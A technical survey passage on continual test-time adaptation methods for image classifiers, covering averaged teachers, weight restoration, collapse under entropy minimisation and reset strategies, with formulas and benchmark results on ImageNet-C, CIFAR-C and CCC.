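$D$ is the number of features, and $\kappa_k$ grows with the number of images that support the class. The estimated gain from replacing the source prediction $s$ with the proposal is

$$G = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, s) - \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, \hat q) .$$

This is positive if the proposal is closer to the evaluator than the source prediction is. GAIN can also apply part of the correction. It considers predictions of the form $p^{(\lambda)}_k \propto s_k^{1-\lambda}\, \hat q_k^{\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and picks the $\lambda$ that maximises

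$$\lambda G - \log \sum_k s_k^{1-\lambda}\, \hat q_k^{\lambda} .$$

This function has no misleading local peaks, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the best value.

Suppose the source model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the proposal is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the evaluator gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The gain is about 0.07 and the best $\lambda$ is about 0.66. The final prediction is roughly 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, so the answer changes to the second class, but with less confidence than in the proposal. If the evaluator's output matched the source model's, $\lambda$ would be 0 and the prediction wouldn't change. Entropy minimisation would push the prediction for this image further towards the first class, regardless of the evidence from earlier images.

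GAIN reached 61.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C and ran 15.9 times as fast as a representative gradient-based method. Its confidence also matched its accuracy almost as well as the source model's did. Its weak point is the evaluator, which relies on the same history as the proposal. If earlier mistakes have moved a class centre, both will be wrong in the same way. As $\kappa_k$ grows, $h_k$ approaches 1 and the evaluator becomes nearly identical to the proposal, so the check is strictest when the method has seen few images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that $G$ is an expected gain under their model and does not guarantee the actual gain. Running GAIN on the mild brightness and fog conditions that hurt BN-adapt and Tent would be a good test of whether it refrains from adapting when it should.

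## Averaged teachers, restored weights and stored experts

Tent trains a model on its own latest predictions, so each mistake directly affects the next update. A second copy of the network that changes more slowly can supply steadier training targets. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to changing data streams with a method called CoTTA, which many later papers modify or challenge.

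### One batch in CoTTA

CoTTA uses three networks that start out identical. The source model never changes, the student learns by gradient updates, and the teacher is a running average of the student. Let $\theta^S$, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be their weights. Each batch goes through four steps:

1. The source model classifies the images. If it is confident, the teacher's ordinary prediction becomes the training target $q$. If it is unsure, the teacher classifies $N$ randomly altered copies of each image and the target is the average, $q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_{\theta'}(\mathrm{aug}_i(x))$.
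2. The student takes one gradient step on the cross-entropy between the target and its own prediction $p$, $L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. All its weights can change, not only the normalisation scales and shifts.
3. The teacher moves slightly towards the student, $\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\theta' + (1-\alpha)\theta$.
4. A few randomly chosen student weights go back to their source values, $\theta \leftarrow M \odot \theta^S + (1-M) \odot \theta$. Each entry of the mask $M$ is 1 with probability $p_r = 0.01$ and 0 otherwise.

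The teacher's prediction is the output. On CIFAR-10-C, Wang and colleagues use 32 copies of each image, altered with colour changes, small shifts, blur, flips and noise. They skip the copies when the source model is confident about an image, because altering easy images sometimes lowered accuracy.

The usual value of $\alpha$ is 0.999. If a weight in the student moves from 0.500 to 0.520, the teacher's copy moves from 0.500 to 0.50002. One bad update therefore barely affects the next targets, but a thousand updates in the same direction will change them noticeably.

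### How much drift restoration allows

The probability that a weight is not restored in $n$ steps is $(1-p_r)^n$. With $p_r = 0.01$, this is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ after 100 steps, so about 63% of the weights have been reset to their source values at least once and the other 37% never have. Restored weights start changing again at the next update, so the student never fully reverts to the source model.

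Suppose every update moves a weight by the same amount $g$. Its average displacement $d$ from the source value then follows

$$d \leftarrow (1-p_r)(d+g), \qquad d \to \frac{1-p_r}{p_r}\,g = 99g .$$

Restoration therefore limits the student to about a hundred updates' worth of change in any one direction. This limit is loose, since the CIFAR experiments use the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.001, and a weight could move by about 0.1 between restorations, which is probably more than the size of most weights in the network. The teacher's weights are also never restored directly, so an error in them can return to the student through the training targets.

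### CoTTA's results in 2022

The original ablation on CIFAR-10-C shows what each part adds. The table gives error (%) for four of the 15 corruptions, in the order they arrive, and the mean over all 15.

| Method | Gaussian noise (1st) | Impulse noise (3rd) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (15th) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN-adapt | 28.1 | 36.3 | 12.6 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
| Tent | 24.8 | 28.6 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
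| Averaged teacher only | 27.2 | 30.8 | 13.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| With altered copies | 24.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 17.4 |
| With restoration (CoTTA) | 24.3 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |

Restoring weights makes little difference at the start but later cuts error on the contrast corruption by three percentage points, as expected if it prevents damage that builds up slowly. On CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA had 32.5% mean error, BN-adapt 35.4% and Tent 60.9%.

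Wang and colleagues also ran a long test on driving scenes, where the network labels every pixel. The test cycled through fog, night, rain and snow ten times, with one update per image and 16,000 updates in all. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. CoTTA's score on fog barely changed, from 70.9% in the first round to 70.8% in the tenth, while Tent's fell from 69.0% to 61.8%. The unadapted model scored 69.1% throughout.

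The copies are expensive. Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *SloMo-Fast*, measured 1.85 seconds of adaptation per batch for CoTTA and 0.01 for Tent.

### Pulling every weight towards the source

Marsden, Döbler and Yang replaced random restoration with a smoother correction in ROID (2024), which keeps averaging the adapted weights with the source weights. In its simplest form, this weight ensembling adds one line after each gradient update:

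$$\theta \leftarrow m\,\theta + (1-m)\,\theta^S .$$

With $m = 0.99$, ensembling shrinks a displacement of $d+g$ to $0.99(d+g)$, so its average effect is the same as that of CoTTA's restoration at 1%. CoTTA fully restores one weight in a hundred, while ensembling moves every weight a hundredth of the way back. Ensembling should disturb the network less, because the displacements of neighbouring weights stay in proportion.

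The pull matters most for random errors. If each update adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance after $n$ updates is $n\sigma^2$. With ensembling, it settles at

$$v = \frac{m^2}{1-m^2}\,\sigma^2 \approx 49\sigma^2 ,$$

compared with $1{,}000\sigma^2$ after 1,000 updates without it. Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *ReservoirTTA*, report the same contrast: the variance grows linearly in methods such as ETA, while weight ensembling or EATA's Fisher penalty keeps it bounded. But the pull can't tell noise from learning, so it also removes part of what the model has learned about the current corruption.

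ROID also gives more weight to images with confident and varied predictions, and corrects its outputs when some classes become more common. In tests by Iftee and colleagues, ROID had 54.5% error on a continual ImageNet-C stream, compared with 82.5% for Tent.

Lee and Chang's CMF (2024), short for continual momentum filtering, lets the anchor move. It uses a Kalman filter, which combines an existing estimate with new, noisy evidence according to how uncertain each is. In *AcTTA*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) reran both CMF and ROID on ImageNet-C and found a small gain for CMF, which lowered error from 59.17% to 59.06% with a ResNet-50 and from 52.91% to 50.85% with a vision transformer. Tent does much better in these runs than in the same paper's continual test, which suggests that the runs restart for each corruption and so provide little evidence about long-term memory.

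With batches of four images, both methods had 99.8% error on the transformer, compared with 62.1% without adaptation. A pull of fixed strength evidently can't keep a model from drifting when the updates are frequent and noisy enough.

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) instead introduces PeTTA, a method that monitors how far the model has diverged towards collapse and adjusts both the pull towards the source weights and how fast the teacher updates. A simple rule of this kind would use a divergence score $d$ between 0 and 1, multiply the penalty for leaving the source weights by $d$, and multiply the student's share in the teacher update by $1-d$. When $d$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalty becomes nine times as strong and the teacher takes in a ninth as much from the student. The developer has to compute feature statistics from the source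 data before release, because PeTTA needs them.

### Averaged teachers on long streams

An averaged teacher may only postpone the damage. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, make this case. They expand the teacher update into

$$\theta'_n = \alpha^n \theta^S + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha^{\,n-i}\,\theta_i .$$

One pass through CIFAR-10-C in batches of 64 takes about 2,344 updates. After $n$ updates, the source weights' direct share of the teacher is $\alpha^n$. At $\alpha = 0.999$, this share is about 10% after one pass and below 1% after two. From then on, the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, all of which were trained on the outputs of earlier teachers.

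The vanishing share isn't harmful by itself, because the coefficients add up to one and a student that stayed at the source weights would keep the teacher there too. But the averaging doesn't correct a student that has drifted, and whether students do drift has to be tested experimentally.

Sójka and colleagues tested CoTTA's training loss with its teacher but without restoration. On one pass through ImageNet-C, the student had 27.3% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. Over 20 passes, the student's average accuracy was 7.9%. They then stopped updating the teacher (equivalent to setting $\alpha = 1$) and used the student's predictions as the output, and accuracy over 20 passes was 31.3%.

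They applied the same change to four complete methods: CoTTA, AdaContrast (which trains features of altered copies of one image to agree), RoTTA (which keeps a memory of recent images) and PETAL (a probabilistic relative of CoTTA). The table gives accuracy (%) over 20 passes with batches of 64, first with the moving teacher and then with the frozen one. The last column averages the two datasets shown and two others, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet classes) and DomainNet-126 (clip art, paintings and sketches).

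| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 81.8 / 85.4 | 18.8 / 40.4 | 47.2 / 57.1 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 / 68.3 | 52.8 / 35.4 | 51.2 / 49.8 |
| RoTTA | 82.3 / 79.7 | 13.2 / 32.9 | 47.3 / 52.2 |
| PETAL | 56.3 / 78.8 | 36.8 / 32.3 | 48.1 / 51.6 |
| PeTTA, unchanged | 83.7 | 36.9 | 55.0 |
| BN-adapt | 79.1 | 31.4 | 51.1 |
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 18.0 | 41.4 |

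Freezing the teacher makes adaptation less likely to reduce accuracy. Across five datasets and two batch sizes, accuracy fell at least one percentage point below the unadapted model's in 21 of 40 cases with moving teachers and in three with frozen ones. Freezing also makes the methods less sensitive to their settings. With a step size ten times larger, CoTTA's accuracy on repeated CIFAR-10-C was 10.3% with the moving teacher and 51.9% with the frozen one. However, RoTTA reached only 4.1% on ImageNet-C at that step size, even with a frozen teacher.

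CoTTA on ImageNet-C is the main exception. With its moving teacher, it had the highest accuracy of any method tested there, and freezing the teacher lowered its accuracy by 17.4 points. But with batches of ten, its accuracy was only 3.8%. Sójka and colleagues also found that CoTTA misclassified a growing number of images that the source model had classified correctly. In a run of 100 passes, even a teacher that moved ten times more slowly ended with far lower accuracy than the frozen one.

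A frozen teacher still normalises each batch with that batch's own statistics, so its predictions are usually the same as BN-adapt's. This makes BN-adapt the right baseline for frozen-teacher methods. Three of the four are within about 1.3 points of it on average. The fourth, AdaContrast, is six points above it and is the only one whose student clearly learned something that lasts.

Long phases of a single corruption can cause the same problem as repeated passes. In *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Roy, Moulick and colleagues (2026) ran CoTTA on ImageNet-C with 5,000 and with 50,000 images per corruption. CoTTA's error on JPEG, the last corruption, was 46.0% in the short stream and 68.6% in the long one, while BN-adapt's error stayed at about 60% in both.

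### Separate weights for each corruption

These anchors preserve what the model learned before release, which Maharana and colleagues describe as the aim of most such methods. But the source weights contain nothing about fog, so a model restored to them after a foggy morning has to adapt again if the fog returns in the evening.

One answer is to store what the model learned. An early version, *Test-time Adaptation in the Dynamic World with Compound Domain Knowledge Management* (2022), manages knowledge from several conditions and gives each its own adaptation rate. Vray and colleagues' ReservoirTTA goes further and keeps several adapted models:

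1. It computes style features for the incoming images, which reflect texture and colour more than the objects shown.
2. It groups these features into clusters as they arrive. Images that fit no existing cluster start a new one.
3. It sends each image to the model for its cluster, which classifies the image and adapts to it.

Snowy inputs then update the snow model and leave the fog model unchanged. *ReservoirTTA* is a plug-in, so the stored models can use an existing adaptation method.

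*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) provides independent accuracy figures for 20 passes through a hard ImageNet-C sequence, on which the unadapted model scored 3.08%. RMT is an averaged-teacher method that also ties features to class averages from the source data. SANTA has no teacher and uses the source model as its anchor.

| Method | 1st pass | 2nd | 7th | 20th |
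|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReservoirTTA | 31.54 | 36.58 | 36.88 | 37.09 |
| RMT | 27.63 | 33.91 | 41.18 | 42.09 |
| RMT without source data | 27.63 | 34.15 | 39.22 | 39.76 |
| RoTTA | 12.45 | 17.22 | 21.88 | 12.96 |
| SANTA | 27.28 | 27.75 | 27.04 | 25.94 |

ReservoirTTA gained five points when the corruptions first returned and then levelled off, as expected if each model resumes where it stopped. RMT ended higher with a single adapting model. Its accuracy levelled off but didn't collapse within 20 passes, even without source data, so the failures that Sójka and colleagues found aren't inevitable. RoTTA's accuracy rose and then fell, which fits their account better.

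### Cheaper stores

A complete copy of a ResNet-50 takes about 100 MB, but a method can store much less than a whole network. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes PACE, which adapts a single vector of 2,304 numbers and needs no gradients. It generates many variations of the vector, keeps those that give the lowest loss on the current images, and repeats. When it detects a change of corruption, it archives the vector and looks for a useful one among those already stored. Each vector takes about 0.0088 MB, so a thousand would need about 9 MB. PACE removes the most redundant vectors to keep the stored set varied.

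Methods for transformers can store other small sets of parameters. DPCore keeps prompts, which are learned vectors that the network processes along with the image. BECoTTA keeps a set of low-rank experts and blends them for each input. A low-rank expert changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a rank-8 change takes 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 for a full change. ViDA combines low-rank and high-rank adapters, so that one part can change more freely than the other.

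A small store, such as a prompt or a short vector, can hold only a small correction, so it may not be enough if a corruption requires the classifier to learn new features rather than readjust old ones.

### Detecting a change that nobody announces

A store is useful only if the method notices when the corruption changes, and the stream does not mark these changes. RDumb++, an extension of the method in *RDumb*, looks for sudden changes in prediction entropy and in the KL divergence between predictions.

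Suppose batches of foggy images have an average entropy of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A batch at 0.90 is eight standard deviations away and almost certainly marks a change. But if the fog turns to snow and the entropy is 0.52, the difference is within the normal variation. Comparing average class probabilities might detect the snow, but it would also raise a false alarm when a motorway camera starts to see mostly lorries. Style features are less prone to this error because they depend less on which objects appear, though they may still separate conditions that need the same correction.

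Setting the threshold involves a similar compromise. If it is too low, the store fills with several experts for the same fog, each trained on few images, and if it is too high, fog and snow share an expert, so training on one overwrites what it learned from the other. Gradual changes are the hardest to handle because no batch differs much from the one before.

### A fast teacher and a slow one

SloMo-Fast tries to retain knowledge of past corruptions without a separate model for each. Iftee and colleagues train one student with two teachers. The fast teacher is an averaged copy of the student, as in CoTTA. It also collects features of confidently classified images, up to ten per class, and averages them into a prototype:

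$$P_c = \frac{\sum_z w_z\, z}{\sum_z w_z}, \qquad w_z = \frac{1}{H(z)} .$$

Two features with entropies of 0.1 and 0.4 would get 80% and 20% of the weight. The slow teacher changes only its normalisation scales and shifts. It learns to place images near the prototype of their class and away from those of other classes, whatever the corruption. The student learns from both teachers, and the final prediction is the sum of the student's and the slow teacher's outputs.

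The written description of a second filter on the stored features conflicts with its formula. According to the description, the filter keeps images whose predictions stay stable when patches are shuffled or the centre is hidden, but the formula keeps images for which these changes lower confidence by at least 0.2. The formula is probably right, since the changes destroy the object's shape and should reduce confidence in a prediction based on shape.

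The main test repeats cycles of corruptions. The table gives average error (%), and the full version updates all the student's weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 17.0 | 34.7 | 59.7 |
| CoTTA | 16.7 | 33.7 | 63.7 |
| ROID | 16.3 | 29.4 | 54.6 |
| SloMo-Fast, light | 15.2 | 28.6 | 52.7 |
| SloMo-Fast, full | 14.6 | 27.5 | 51.9 |

SloMo-Fast leads in every column, but the paper gives two figures for its CIFAR-10-C error, 14.6% in this comparison and 12.4% in a second one. The second comparison also lists ReservoirTTA at 14.6% and LCoTTA, which confines updates to a few directions in weight space, at 13.9%. If 14.6% is the correct figure for SloMo-Fast, it ties with ReservoirTTA and has a higher error than LCoTTA on this dataset.

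The cycles also seem to strain a method's stability less than the ordinary CIFAR-100-C sequence, which is a single pass through all 15 corruptions. In the same paper, Tent had 62.2% error on that sequence and only 34.7% on the cycles.

SloMo-Fast keeps CoTTA's random restoration. Removing it raised error on ImageNet-C from 52.80% to 55.43%, more than removing any of the three training losses did. The source weights apparently still help even with the prototypes and the slow teacher.

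### Clean accuracy after adaptation

All these scores come from corrupted images. Few papers also measure whether the model still recognises ordinary ones. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) set out a careful method, which tests a copy of the model on the source domain after each cycle and then discards the copy so that the test can't influence the model.

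Kim and colleagues measured clean error on CIFAR-100 after every corruption in the stream. Their own method, AcTTA, adapts the activation functions, which control how much of each value passes to the next layer. A common one, ReLU, passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. AcTTA replaces an activation $\phi$ with

$$g(x) = \phi(u) + \left[\lambda_{\text{neg}} + (\lambda_{\text{pos}} - \lambda_{\text{neg}})\,\sigma(\beta u)\right]u, \qquad u = x - c ,$$

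where $\sigma$ is a smooth switch from 0 to 1. With $c$ and both slopes at zero, this is the original function. If noise has lowered a useful value to −0.2, ReLU would erase it, but with $c = -0.5$ and the slopes still at zero it passes through as 0.3.

| Method | Mean error on corrupted images | Clean error after 1st corruption | Clean error after 15th |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN-adapt | 39.58 | 27.69 | 27.47 |
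| Tent | 40.87 | 26.65 | 48.40 |
| CoTTA | 38.22 | 34.31 | 34.05 |
| AcTTA with Tent's loss | 34.89 | 28.40 | 28.32 |

Tent's error on clean images nearly doubles. CoTTA's hardly changes, but after the first corruption it is more than six points above BN-adapt's, so measuring forgetting from that point would miss the loss. AcTTA has the lowest error on corrupted images and ends within a point of BN-adapt on clean ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to not changing the network's weights. They give no clean error for the unadapted network, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy was lost in total.

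Roy and colleagues do give that baseline. Their method, DMSE, sets the teacher's momentum from the average prediction entropy $e$ of each batch:

$$\alpha = \min(0.99 + 0.01\,e,\; 1) .$$

At an entropy of 0.3, $\alpha$ is 0.993 and the teacher's current weights lose half their influence in about 100 batches. At 0.9 this takes almost 700 batches, and at 1.0 or above the teacher doesn't change. The rule assumes that uncertain batches produce bad updates. DMSE also returns the teacher to the source weights when the entropy falls below 0.2, a sign of overconfidence.

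On ImageNet-C with 50,000 images per corruption, DMSE had 57.5% error, compared with 70.2% for a fixed momentum. The reset may account for much of this difference, because in the shorter stream DMSE had 58.1% error with the reset and 59.9% without it, compared with 59.6% for a fixed momentum.

The source model had 23.7% error on clean CIFAR-100 images. After 15 corruptions, with adaptation switched off, the error on clean images was 24.4% for DMSE, 25.3% for RMT and 23.6% for SANTA. When DMSE could adapt to the clean images during the test, its error was 23.5%, so the damage was small and easy to repair. Roy and colleagues accept DMSE's 0.7-point loss in exchange for letting the teacher move more freely.

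### Learning or only avoiding loss

A model that never updates forgets nothing, so low forgetting alone doesn't show that a method works. A method's gain over BN-adapt on corrupted images shows whether the model learned anything from its updates. On CIFAR-100-C, DMSE, RMT and SANTA each had about 30% error, compared with 35.4% for BN-adapt, so all three learned something. The frozen-teacher version of PETAL was half a point above BN-adapt on average and learned almost nothing beyond what its teacher already provided.

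That gain can still be temporary. SANTA kept its clean accuracy best, but in the ImageNet-C test it gained only half a point on the second pass through the corruptions and was below its starting level by the last. RMT lost the most clean accuracy but improved the most on repeated corruptions, gaining 6.3 points by the second pass and 14.5 by the last. Clean accuracy and these gains were measured on different datasets, so the pattern is only suggestive, but we would expect it if SANTA's anchor protects the source model's ability by discarding most of what SANTA learns about each corruption.

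Even RMT's gain is hard to interpret. The repeated passes reuse both the photographs and the corruptions, so the student may have learned about the photographs rather than the corruptions.

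## Collapse over long streams and the use of resets

A camera that runs all day can send its classifier millions of images, far more than most adaptation tests contain. Over a stream that long, small errors can build up until the model collapses and predicts only a few classes. Recent work explains how this collapse starts and tests an old remedy, which is to reset the model to its source weights and restart adaptation.

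### How a skew becomes collapse

The problems that lead to collapse often start before the first update. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) recorded how often a model predicted each class before and after entropy minimisation. Two of their four tests used ImageNet-C, and the other two used microscope images of breast tissue from hospitals that had supplied no training images.

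| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

The unadapted model already labels about a quarter of the foggy images as geysers, or about 16 in a batch of 64, probably because fog makes many scenes look like one. The other 48 predictions are spread across many classes, so their gradients partly cancel, while the gradients from the 16 all point the same way. The update changes scales and shifts that every image shares, so it raises the geyser logit for the other foggy images too. Some of them switch to geyser, so the next batch contains more geyser predictions and produces a stronger update toward that class.

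At hospital 4, a moderate skew shrank during adaptation, so a skew doesn't always grow. With data from only two hospitals, it is unclear how large a skew must be to grow rather than shrink.

In *SaTeen*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure the skew as the share of images that the model assigns to the class it predicts most often. They prove, under certain assumptions, that once this share is large enough, entropy minimisation moves the weights in a direction that raises it further. The theorem includes no value for this threshold. Its printed inequality also uses the gradient where it should use the update, which points in the opposite direction.

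Their experiments support the fog example. On the same kind of network, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, accuracy in fog was 33.6% without adaptation, 3.7% with Tent and 5.2% with SAR. But SAR's accuracy in fog was 44.7% when fog came tenth in a stream of corruptions. Earlier adaptation may have reduced the skew before the fog arrived, although the two experiments may also have used different step sizes.

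The last stage of the loop follows from the entropy formula. *CAMA* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, considers a batch in which every image has the same top class $k$. An image's entropy $H$ is never less than $-\log p_k$, so $p_k \ge e^{-H}$. Averaging over the batch gives

$$\bar p_k \ge e^{-\bar H} ,$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ and $\bar H$ is the average entropy. An average entropy of 0.5 means that class $k$ has at least 61% of the probability, and 0.1 means at least 90%. Lowering the entropy of such a batch therefore has only one possible result.

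Both groups propose remedies that act directly on the skew. Nielen and colleagues divide each image's loss by $K\hat P$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\hat P$ is the recent share of the predicted class. With 1,000 classes, a geyser prediction gets a weight of 0.004 if geysers make up 25.5% of recent predictions, and a weight of 1 if they make up their fair share of 0.1%. This could backfire on a motorway camera, where cars really are common and many of the rare predictions are mistakes. Liu and colleagues shuffle patches of each image and check whether the prediction changes. If the model still predicts "geyser" after the shuffling has broken up the object, the prediction was probably based on the fog. Images whose predictions depend on shape can get up to 16 times the weight of images with confident predictions that don't.

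A model can also lose its accuracy without any class taking over. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues adapted a tiny two-class model with Tent's loss. Its inputs had one direction that separated the classes and another, nearly at right angles, that mostly contained noise. With moderate noise, accuracy rose and stayed high, but with more noise it rose and then fell, because the model could lower its entropy further by relying on the noise. The model had no offset and its data were centred, so its predictions stayed evenly split between the classes throughout, and a detector that looks for a dominant class would miss the failure.

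A long stream alone isn't enough to cause collapse. Tent didn't collapse when Press and colleagues ran it on repeated CIFAR-10-C corruptions for 100 million images.

### A stream that changes slowly for 7.5 million images

The usual long test joins the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues found it too short to tell a stable method from one that slowly fails. Its difficulty also jumps whenever the corruption changes, which makes a gradual decline hard to see. Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), is ten times as long and holds the difficulty nearly constant.

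They built it in four steps:

1. They applied two corruptions to each image, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. They measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination, which took more than 463 million altered images.
3. For each pair of corruptions, they chose a path that fades one out and the other in while keeping that accuracy near a target. The targets are 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard.
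4. At each step along the path, they drew 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, cropped and flipped them at random, and applied the two corruptions.

A path on CCC-Hard has 41 steps, so at the middle speed the change from one corruption to the next takes 82,000 images, and the stream contains about 90 such changes. Each difficulty has nine streams, one for each combination of three speeds and three orders. Each validation photograph appears about 150 times in a stream, though rarely with the same crop and corruption.

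The table gives accuracy (%) for a ResNet-50, averaged over each whole stream.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| BN-adapt | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

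ETA has the second-highest accuracy on the shorter stream but almost zero accuracy on CCC-Medium. Of the seven published methods that train weights, all but EATA fell below the unadapted model on at least one difficulty. When the network was a vision transformer, EATA also fell below it on CCC-Medium, with 38.5% accuracy against 42.0%. Press and colleagues use "collapse" for any accuracy below the unadapted model's, which is broader than the few-class state described above. BN-adapt stays above the unadapted model throughout the table.

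### Starting again every thousand batches

RDumb is ETA, except that it resets all the adapted weights to their source values after every 1,000 batches. Maharana and colleagues define continual test-time adaptation in a way that forbids resets, but a deployed system could easily perform them. Methods such as CoTTA and ROID already keep a copy of the source weights.

The rule works because ETA learns quickly. On four ImageNet-C corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for choosing settings, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy on these corruptions varied little with the reset interval. It was 46.0% with a reset every 500 batches, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

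Resetting doesn't guarantee a better result than not adapting the model at all. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer scored 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb. A reset at batch 1,000 comes too late if adaptation ruins the model within a few hundred batches.

### Resetting some layers when predictions narrow

Lim, Hwang and Lee designed Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR) to reset only when and where needed. ASR, introduced in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (March 2026), adds a few operations to an existing method such as ETA or ROID.

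**The score.** ASR averages the logits over a batch, applies the softmax to get probabilities $\hat p_c$, and computes

$$C_t = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c .$$

This is entropy with the sign reversed, so a higher score means more concentrated predictions. With four classes and equal probabilities, the score is $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$. If one class has 97% and the others 1% each, it is

$$0.97 \log 0.97 + 3 \times 0.01 \log 0.01 \approx -0.17 .$$

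Averaging logits instead of probabilities gives images with confident predictions more influence. Suppose one image has logits of 10 and 0, and another has 0 and 2. Their average probabilities are about 0.56 and 0.44, but their average logits are 5 and 1, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02. Lim and colleagues want this effect because confident predictions drive collapse. When they averaged probabilities instead, accuracy on CCC-Hard was 0.69%.

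**The running average.** ASR compares each score with

$$\bar C_t = \mu\,\bar C_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,C_t .$$

The average starts at the score for predictions spread evenly over half the classes, which is $-\log 2 \approx -0.69$ with four classes. For a ResNet-50, $\mu = 0.85 + 0.15\,\phi$, where $\phi$ is the share of images on which the adapted and source models disagree. If they disagree on 40% of a batch whose predictions are evenly spread over all four classes, $\mu$ is 0.91 and the average moves from −0.69 to −0.76.

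**The trigger.** If $C_t$ is above the previous average, ASR resets part of the model and returns the average to its starting value.

**The layers.** The share of layers to reset, counted back from the output, is

$$r = 0.5 + 20\,(C_t - \bar C_{t-1}) ,$$

up to a maximum of 1. A score 0.01 above the average resets the last 70% of the layers, and one 0.025 above resets them all. ASR starts from the output because earlier research found that wrong labels damage those layers first.

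**The recovery.** A penalty then pulls important weights towards values they held before:

$$L = L_{\text{adapt}} + \lambda_F \sum_i \bar F_i\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2, \qquad \lambda_F = 5\phi^2 .$$

Here $\bar\theta_i$ is a long-run average of weight $i$, and $\bar F_i$ is that weight's importance, estimated from squared gradients as in EATA. Between resets, ASR keeps a temporary average that counts every batch equally, so that the last and most damaged updates don't dominate. At each reset, it adds the temporary average to the long-run average with a coefficient of 0.1. In the paper, the long-run averages start at zero, so after the first reset the penalty would pull weights towards a tenth of their usual size, though the code may correct for this.

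### What the trigger detects

Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the concentration score and accuracy, but by their own formula it should be negative, because collapse raises the score and lowers accuracy. If the correlation were really positive, ASR would reset the model when it was working best. They probably reported the absolute value or plotted entropy. The test also used ETA on CCC-Hard, where the model soon collapses and stays that way, so a strong correlation may mostly reflect the difference between a working model and a collapsed one, and it doesn't show that the score gives early warning of collapse.

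ASR's running average changes only when the new score is at or below it, so between resets it can only fall. Eventually an ordinary fluctuation will exceed it and trigger a reset, even if the model is healthy. How long this takes depends on the data. Lim and colleagues argue that the average rises when a stream is naturally dominated by a few classes, which would prevent false alarms, but their algorithm doesn't allow it to rise. A stream whose scores always exceeded the starting value would cause a reset after every batch.

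False alarms seem to do little harm, however. When Lim and colleagues deliberately made them more common in one experiment, accuracy improved. They also compared accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset, using ETA on CCC-Hard. About 40% of the resets on RDumb's fixed schedule lowered accuracy, by 11.55 points on average, and recovery took 214 batches. About 38% of ASR's resets lowered accuracy, by 2.50 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches. By this measure, ASR's timing is hardly better than a fixed schedule, but its harmful resets lower accuracy far less and for a shorter time.

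Partial resets also mattered most in the ablation, which used ROID as the base method. Complete ASR had 21.36% accuracy on one CCC-Hard stream. Always resetting every layer reduced this to 15.99%, while always resetting the last half gave 20.80%. Replacing the trigger with a reset every 20,000 steps gave 17.16%, so the trigger's timing helps too. Removing the recovery penalty gave 20.18%.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) uses a different detector, which avoids mistaking a skewed stream for a skewed model. The detector keeps a memory bank of earlier examples, periodically reclassifies them with the current model, and measures the share assigned to the largest class. The bank doesn't depend on the current camera input, so a rise in that share is better evidence that the model has changed.

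### The results on ResNet-50

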